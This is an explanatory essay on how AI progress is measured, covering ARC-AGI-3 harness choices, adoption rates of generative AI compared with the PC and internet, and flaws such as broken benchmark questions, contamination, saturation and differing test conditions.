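ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of what went wrong before the summer. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to point the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce a pattern on the screen.

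*Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's page on its tests of the model, reports that Opus 5 scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Anthropic didn't explain the jump, and The Decoder considers it plausible that targeted training contributed. Targeted training may also have helped models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the earlier tests, which consist of still puzzles on coloured grids. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours without being told the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC puzzles, and it suspects that developers also generated new ones for practice. If developers now do the same with games, the models don't come to the test as beginners, though many of the human testers had presumably played video games too.

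### Whether the player may remember its thoughts

The last two scores in the table are both for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and short notes. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of losing the beginning, a technique called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

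The Foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. In its trials, a harness that researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains its designers' understanding of the games, unlike OpenAI's settings, which the company uses in its ordinary products. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted this distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings open to all the provider's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different developers' models run under different settings.

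ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for results with a developer's own settings as well as on the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's settings, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% with a little reasoning and 62.7% with the most. The dip fits OpenAI's complaint that the harness discards private reasoning, because a model with reasoning switched off has to write out any reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

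TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models ran on different harnesses. On the harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also relays the criticism that rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness. The choice of harness matters for ranking companies, but much less for comparing a model with a person. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the test that produced the 99.9% is more like the one they took.

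### Fewer actions than people

With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Instead, models tend either to fail to figure out a game or to figure it out and then play about as efficiently as people.

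*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a November 2026 preprint, found the same pattern with an agent that writes and runs search programs. In one run, the agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, and on those it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as people did. Its mean score was only 59.4%, largely because it failed the other levels. The human testers had no programming tools. ARC Prize doesn't treat scores on the public games as evidence of progress, because anyone can study those games in advance.

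*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. By that definition, Astra now learns these games faster than people do. In Chollet's original definition, however, the denominator includes both prior knowledge and experience, and the number of actions measures only experience. Astra's prior knowledge includes its whole training, which presumably involved far more reading than a person could do in a lifetime. The test also doesn't count the reasoning a model does before each action, which may run to pages.

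Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives some idea of how much that knowledge helps. Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch on about 1,000 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, without any general text, and it solved 44% of the public test puzzles. Opus 5, which could draw on all its pretraining, scored 97.5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Vakde's model is a much better example of learning from little data, although it is far worse at the test.

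People still learn these games more cheaply. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 at list prices, or $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they tried and $5 more if they solved it. It also calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Astra's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as energy.

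ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most people who solve one need only minutes. Learning a trade takes years, and the feedback is often late or wrong. No test has yet compared people and models on that kind of learning.

### What remains after the conversation

Astra solved the games without changing any of its parameters. It learned only from the text in front of it, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2024, Google tested this kind of learning by giving Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and about 400 example sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, that nearly all the benefit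 in such tests comes from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar.

A model is unchanged after a conversation ends. A person who has played nine unfamiliar games may approach the tenth with more skill, but a model that starts a fresh conversation for each game gains nothing from the first nine. Some products save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. The notes preserve facts and advice, but they take up room in the prompt and don't change what the model can do without them.

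Developers don't let a released model keep learning partly because new training can destroy old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. When they trained a model on new facts in the usual way, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89%. A standard method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model still lowered the score by 71%. Their method, which adjusts only the few memory entries that the new facts use most, lowered it by 11% for the same amount of new learning. Even an 11% loss would add up quickly if it happened every week. Developers would also have to keep rechecking the safety of a model that changes after release, and prevent one customer's secrets from reaching another.

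Models can also write down what they learned. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, another company's model, then scored 96.4% using these manuals. People have passed on skills through manuals for centuries. This works well for a game whose rules fit on a few pages, but people can't learn to ride a motorcycle from a manual alone.

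### One learner, many copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that machines learn faster than people. In a 2023 BBC interview, he compared AI to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Identical copies of a model can train on different data and combine the resulting changes to their parameters. Human brains are wired differently from one another, so a teacher can't transfer the strengths of her neural connections to a pupil and has to rely on explanation, demonstration and practice.

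Developers already use this advantage in training. AlphaZero's 5,000 chips played separate games, but a single network learned from all of them, so it could fit 19 million games into four hours. Pooling experience this way shortens the time a model takes to learn but doesn't reduce the total experience it needs.

Copying a model reduces the experience needed per trained worker. Llama 3.1 learned from about 16 trillion words or word fragments, which comes to 16 million per copy if a million copies are running. That is less than a sixth of the upper estimate for what a 13-year-old has heard. Sending the model's 810 gigabytes of parameters to another data centre takes about 11 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school.

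Hinton's argument applies much less after release, because copies that have stopped learning have nothing new to share. A million copies may discover a million useful tricks in a day, but they are all lost unless someone collects them for the next round of training. Copies also have the same faults, so an error one makes is likely to appear in all the others.

For decades, people have been able to copy software in minutes, and a chess program on a floppy disk could bring strong play to any home computer. But programmers first had to write the skill down as rules, and they never managed to do this well for skills such as translating or recognising faces. Training produces such skills without anyone having to spell out the rules, and people can then copy the trained model as easily as any other file.

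## How quickly people and firms took up AI

A trained model is easy to copy, so a developer can offer a new one to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. People who say AI moves faster than earlier technologies therefore often point to how fast its audience grew. The share of people who use a technology, unlike a benchmark score, means roughly the same thing for computers in 1984 as for chatbots in 2024. Many people also expect fast adoption to predict a large economic effect (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

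But the number of users doesn't measure how capable a technology is or how fast it improves. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, which were its most capable, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Better test scores hadn't led many people to use these models, but use rose dramatically once OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 chose for the user when to reason. Threads, a social network that drew on Instagram's existing users, at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT without any notable technical advance.

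### The case for a record

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The later figure is about one person in seven worldwide, and the increase amounts to growth of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* recounts the better-known claim, reported in headlines in February 2023, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That figure was an outside estimate of monthly users, which includes anyone who tried the chatbot even once during the month. OpenAI's weekly count is stricter because it includes only people who used ChatGPT that week, and by that count ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million users.

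The best evidence on the United States comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter since August 2024, when more than 5,000 people took part, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The survey follows the methods of the government's Current Population Survey. People with jobs say whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who says yes to either counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

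By this definition, 44.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in the first survey and 61.8% in the latest, from May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). If almost nobody used generative AI before ChatGPT, the share rose about 26 percentage points a year until the first survey and about 10 points a year after that. Some slowing is normal, because the most eager people sign up first and a share can't exceed 100%.

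Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same data for its headline claim that generative AI reached 53% "population-level adoption" within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The 53% matches the average of the economists' four surveys in 2025, so it describes American adults under 65 rather than the world. In the same paragraph, Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th among countries, at 28.3%, using a Microsoft figure that is just over half the 53%.

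Bick and his co-authors measure computer adoption from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, and internet adoption from 1995, when the US government opened the internet's main network to commercial traffic. About 20% of adults used a computer three years after the IBM PC's release, and 20% used the internet two years after the network opened. Generative AI is well ahead of both, even with its slower growth since 2024.

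The result for use at work is less certain. In a draft, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that workers had taken up generative AI as fast as the PC, but the published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, reports that they took it up faster. Between the two versions, the estimate for overall use in 2024 rose from nearly 40% to 45%.

### When the clock starts

Counting from the first mass-market product is reasonable, but it leaves out the years when a technology existed and few people wanted it or could get it. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind both, in June 2017.

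The table divides the share of users in an early survey by the years since each starting point. That share was 44.6% for AI in August 2024, 20% for the internet in 1997 and 20% for the PC in 1984. The three starting points for the internet are the opening of 1995, the first commercial dial-up service in 1989 and the research network ARPANET in 1969. Those for the PC are the IBM PC, the Altair kit of 1975 and the first commercial microprocessor in 1971.

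| Clock starts at | Generative AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | 26 points a year | 10 | 6.7 |
| First commercial product | 10.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Research milestone | 6.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

When all three technologies' start dates are moved earlier, as a fair comparison requires, AI spread faster than the PC and the internet in every case. Moving only AI's start date eliminates its lead. Counted from GPT-3, AI spread about as fast as the internet did from 1995, or slightly slower using the draft's 40% figure. Counted from the Transformer, it spread more slowly than both the internet from 1995 and the PC from 1981.

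Even this comparison depends on which milestone is the starting point. Counting from the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, AI adoption grew by 0.7 points a year, the same as the internet counted from ARPANET. These averages are also crude, because adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, and the first AI survey took place at a later stage of the technology than the first computer survey did.

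AI was also much easier for people to start using than the PC. An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran in a browser on phones and computers people already owned, over networks they already paid for. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people in the 1990s waited for PCs to get cheaper, tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and then bought a slow, expensive connection to a network with few websites. The internet also used existing infrastructure, since dial-up ran over telephone lines. Each of these technologies spread using equipment already in place from earlier ones, and AI had the most to build on.

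### Light use, and firms that change slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparison with the PC leaves out the PC's price and how much people used each technology. When 40% of American adults used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They say that, depending on the measure, AI adoption may well have been "much slower than PC adoption". Testing that possibility would require an estimate of how many hours people spent at their PCs in the early 1980s.

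Use has become somewhat heavier since. Bick and his co-authors' draft estimated that 1% to 5% of work hours were assisted by AI, with time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of users now use the tools every week, but only a quarter use them every day. Since 62% of adults use AI, about 15% of adults use it daily. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) cites a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, which found that half used AI at work in February 2026 and 13% did so daily.

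Firms report much lower adoption than workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's business survey to put the share of US firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. By July 2026, the Census figure was 22%. Both Census figures come from a question about AI use in any business function, which the Bureau introduced in late 2025. Before that change, the adoption rate had grown 68% in a year. From November to July, it grew at an annual rate of about 35%, but the change of question makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is a real slowdown.

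Part of the gap between firms and workers arises because a large company employs many workers but counts as only one firm. Suppose a town has nine shops with four workers each and one company with 164. If only the company uses AI, 10% of the firms use it, but 82% of the workers have an employer that does. Surveys of larger organisations accordingly give much higher numbers. Stanford HAI cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. But most were still far from reorganising their work around it, and even in IT, about two-thirds reported no use of AI agents.

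Country rankings of AI use can reverse depending on who is surveyed. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that worker surveys show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while firm surveys show the opposite. But when researchers surveyed senior executives in seven countries in mid-2026, they found more AI use in US firms than in British and German ones.

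Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to take up AI slowly. They argue that a developer can now make a capability available in a day, but people and institutions have to change before it is useful. A worker can learn a new tool fairly predictably, but a new procedure may need a change in the law or the agreement of several departments. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay. They also warn against reading too much into surveys of professionals. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

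### The reply that people don't wait for institutions

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Their essay had relied partly on about 50 uses of prediction software, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance that still depend mostly on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project regards these uses as left over from the 2010s. A hospital that wanted a program to predict sepsis had to negotiate a contract, connect the program to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants to check a treatment plan with ChatGPT can just type it in, with or without the hospital's approval.

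The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The American Medical Association's figure for doctors is 12%, so the two surveys almost certainly asked about different things. That rise among legal professionals is about six times as fast as recent growth among American adults in general. Legal professionals may be unusually keen on AI, but so large a jump could also mean that the two samples differed.

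The gap between workers and firms gives the argument some support, because it is what one would expect if many employees used AI on their own initiative. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since an employee who uses a chatbot privately may write faster while the firm's procedures stay the same.

The AI Futures Project also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It prefers to measure what users are willing to pay. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from AI tools, the value users get beyond what they pay, rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year in the United States, even though most of the tools are free or nearly free. A low price therefore doesn't mean that people place little value on a product, although it does make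 the product easier to try.

AI adoption among Americans has mostly kept rising, as the AI Futures Project predicted when it wrote of its adoption figures, "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be." *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows use at work slipping from 33% to 31% in late 2024 before climbing to 45%. A separate survey by Jonathan Hartley and others, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks, recently found a decline. Executives expect little further spread among firms. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years.

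The AI Futures Project's main prediction depends less on national averages than on early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies use their own models to build better ones, progress can speed up while most offices carry on as before. OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily, so adoption is not the obstacle there. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right about hospitals and courts, because their argument is about when AI affects society and allows for rapid progress in the laboratory.

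### Two centuries of adoption lags

The PC and the internet are only two comparisons, and both are recent. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner. The delay averaged more than a century for steamships and motor ships and less than 20 years for PCs.

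Given that trend, a major technology of the 2020s should spread faster than the PC did, as AI has. How far AI is ahead of the trend depends again on which date counts as its invention. Most countries got ChatGPT within days of its release. That was five and a half years after the Transformer, which would be a very short lag, but 64 years after the perceptron, which would be longer than Comin and Hobijn's average.

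Their lag is based on when a technology arrives in a country, but people there may still use it very little. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. AI reached most of the world almost at once, but its use is very uneven. In Microsoft's figures for late 2025, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates used AI. Use was generally lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where incomes are also lower.

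## Why rates of progress are hard to compare

AI spread faster than the internet if adoption of each is counted from its first mass-market product, but no faster if AI adoption is counted from when GPT-3 went on sale, more than two years earlier. Every rate of progress depends on similar choices of unit, period, tasks and test conditions, and each choice can change the result several-fold.

### Which numbers can be divided

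Statisticians classify measurement scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the runner-up was a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. *Interval scaling* (2021) gives temperature as an example. The difference between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius is the same as between 10 and 20, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so division makes sense. Ten dollars is twice five dollars, and the ratio stays the same when both sums are converted into yen.

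As measures of ability, benchmark percentages are closer to an ordinal scale than a ratio scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains why using FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 problems need.

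Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as an interval scale, so differences between scores are meaningful but percentage gains are not. A gain from 150 to 165 is 10% of the starting score, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gain would be 30%. Time horizons, by contrast, are measured in minutes, so their ratios are meaningful.

Naam uses the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times, growing eightfold. Here is that growth for an invented series of models whose horizon starts at 30 minutes.

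| | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 30 minutes |
| After 1 year | 165 | 4 hours |
| After 2 years | 180 | 32 hours |
| After 3 years | 195 | 256 hours |

The ECI gains 15 points every year, while the time horizon gains three and a half hours in the first year and 224 hours in the third. Charts of the same models would therefore show steady progress on the ECI but rapid acceleration in the time horizon. The rule relating the two measures is only approximate, but Ho and colleagues found nearly the same relationship on their original scale, where steady growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to 7.6-fold yearly growth in the time horizon. Their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

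The phrase "three times more capable" therefore has no fixed meaning. O'Neill and colleagues base it on the 80% time horizon, and tripling that takes 1.58 doublings, or about eight ECI points. On the ECI, the same year's progress would be a rise from 150 to 158. The factor of three describes task length, and it applies to capability only if capability is proportional to task length.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) shows how odd it is to assume that capability is proportional to time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Under that assumption, capability grew more between these two models than it had from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At the 80% level, the step is about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still a lot for one new version. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a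 task rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. If so, an AI system whose ability grew steadily would have an exponentially growing time horizon.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of time horizons, because they estimate something in the real world. These positions are compatible. An hour is a good unit for the length of a task, but nobody has shown that it is a good unit for ability.

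The ECI's equal steps also depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale. This alone matters little for the overall trend, but the benchmarks also changed just when progress seemed to speed up, which is a more serious problem. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do, and they mostly test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. METR's suite has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones, and scores start to rise faster at about the point where models reach the longer tasks.

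Lewis concludes that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artefact that both measures share, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, does not join older tests to newer ones. This fits his account, but WeirdML's record is short. Even if he is right, models did start improving faster at the kind of work in the new tests.

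Measuring progress in dollars or FLOP avoids most of these difficulties and is the best available remedy for the problem of units. A study of falling prices uses a benchmark only to identify the models that reach an old score, so an ordinal scale is enough. It then divides one price by another. Zhu's index instead relied on the size of the gaps between models, so its result changed a lot when the capability scale changed.

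The remedy covers only what some earlier model could already do. When a model does something for the first time, there is no older price to compare with. Lewis, who thinks money is the least bad measure, would look at what people will pay for the upgrade, but that measures how much the improvement is worth to them rather than how large it is.

### The period and the choice of measure

The price of achieving a fixed AI score halves more than four times as often as the cost of sequencing a genome did over its whole record, but only about twice as often as that cost did in the six years when it fell fastest. Anyone who compares AI's recent rate with another technology's long-run average has therefore largely decided the result in advance.

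The fastest stretch of any record is also partly luck. Suppose a technology's cost falls exponentially at a rate of 0.50 a year, so that a dollar buys 1.65 times as much each year, with random yearly shocks of 0.40, the size that Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for such a technology. Over 36 years, the fastest of its twelve three-year periods would typically show an improvement of about 2.4-fold a year, even though the underlying rate stayed the same. Someone who saw only those three years would greatly overestimate that rate.

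Picking the fastest of many measures also overstates the rate of progress. Suppose 20 measures of AI all improve threefold a year, but each has so little data that its estimate is typically off by a factor of two. The highest of the 20 estimates would then be about 11-fold. The real spread is wider, with Epoch AI's early price trends ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Other technologies also have faster and slower measures, such as cost per base and cost per genome for DNA sequencing, so anyone who quotes AI's fastest measure should compare it with sequencing's fastest.

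Choosing the method before seeing the results helps with both problems. In its study of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI decided in advance to judge its curves mainly by how well they forecast the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all four. One version connected record-setting models with straight lines, so that a company couldn't appear to speed up just by releasing small upgrades more often.

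Anyone who chooses a rule for measuring AI's progress today already knows what the famous charts look like, and AI's record is short whichever rule they choose.

### Broken questions

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

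If no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. A score of 5% then corresponds to at most 8% of the sound problems, so the corrections explain almost none of the rise to 97.6%. They matter much more for scores in the middle of the scale. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, so it could have solved as many as 61% of the sound problems. Ignoring this could overstate the progress from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra by more than 20 points.

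Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the update raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same. The old version therefore worked fairly well for ranking models, despite its errors.

Errors in a benchmark can also make progress look too slow. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software repairs, and a model completes one if its code passes the project's automatic tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which prompted OpenAI to investigate. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the problem description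 never mentioned.

That share comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from models running out of problems they could fairly solve.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the test's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 passes must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass, but the engineers gave this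 as the main fault for only about 69 tasks. For the remaining passes, the models must have guessed an unstated requirement or used information they already had about it.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests the industry uses. But it published examples that any programmer can check, and neither audit makes it look good, because it had helped create the first benchmark and promoted the second.

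Correcting faulty questions is getting easier because models can now help to find the mistakes. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which announced the result before people had finished checking it. But after a correction, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone reruns the old models, and Epoch AI has done this only for some notable models. Rerunning every model costs money, and outsiders can't rerun a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it.

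### Leaked answers and full marks

A model can pass a test because the answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes during training.

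To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some problems. Google's model did so once when given only the problem's identification code. The problems come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data, so this can happen without cheating. Contamination raises scores while unfair tests lower them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

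Benchmark makers usually keep their questions secret to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI publishes only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the problems Epoch AI holds back.

| | Open to OpenAI | Held back |
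|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If the model had learned the answers, it should have scored higher in the first column, but in Tier 4 it scored much lower. Neither difference is statistically significant. Only 20 problems were held back in Tier 4, so each one changes the score by five percentage points, and this check could detect only heavy contamination.

Keeping test questions secret causes other difficulties. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to a company's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security. So many requests failed there that Epoch tested the model on a sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that people who can't see the problems have no good way to interpret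 a score on them.

Even a clean test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says benchmarks tend to become saturated in this way within one to three years. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. A far better model could solve only one more, so a chart of the scores would level off even if models kept improving.

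Gaps in difficulty between a test's problems can hide progress in the same way. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* discusses AI systems' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The systems solved easy to medium problems, which earlier systems had been close to solving. They failed the remaining problem, but it was so hard that this ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Any improvement between those two levels would have left the score unchanged.

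Unsolved problems avoid both contamination and saturation, at least for a while. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, which got nearly full marks on Tier 4, solved two of them (3%).

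A score so close to zero has the opposite problem from saturation, because models of very different ability can all fail every question. Contamination can also return, since a later model may learn from solutions that an earlier one found. The choice of questions is also highly subjective, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty.

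### Tools, attempts and money

Two laboratories that test the same AI model can get very different scores, depending on what they let the model use, whereas they should get nearly the same number of watts when they measure the same solar panel under standard light.

More attempts raise the share of problems that a model solves at least once. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent solved 49% in only 16 runs, including 14 problems that no other model had solved. It was the only model in the comparison that could search the web, which probably explains most of those 14. If a chart showed a model without web search followed by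 one with it, gains from the search tool would look like progress in the model.

Test conditions can change even when one organisation runs the benchmark. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per FrontierMath problem, because models were increasingly running out. It repeated the test only for some recent, high-scoring models, so a trend across that date may compare new models on a large budget with old ones on a small one. Technical faults can also affect scores. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but network errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark those as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, which is very unlikely, it would have scored 19%.

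Developers' own results are even harder to compare. The FrontierMath scores OpenAI reported for its early reasoning models differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have used a better harness, let the models compute for longer, or tested them on a different subset of the problems.

A common harness removes one of these differences, but it can handicap a model that works best with other settings, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now reports results with both the common harness and the developer's own, which at least shows how large the effect is.

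Tests need a spending limit because a developer can often buy a higher score with more computation. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same harness and $300 per problem, or at most $20,400 for the whole test. This allows a fair comparison between models tested in the same month, but comparisons over several years are harder to interpret. If prices keep falling, $300 will buy much more computation next year, and a model could score higher without being any better. A token limit would avoid that problem, but it would favour models that reason briefly and ignore what each token costs. The fixed sum is more useful to customers, who benefit as much from cheaper computation as from a better model. To measure how fast the models themselves improve, researchers would have to run the old ones again at the new prices.
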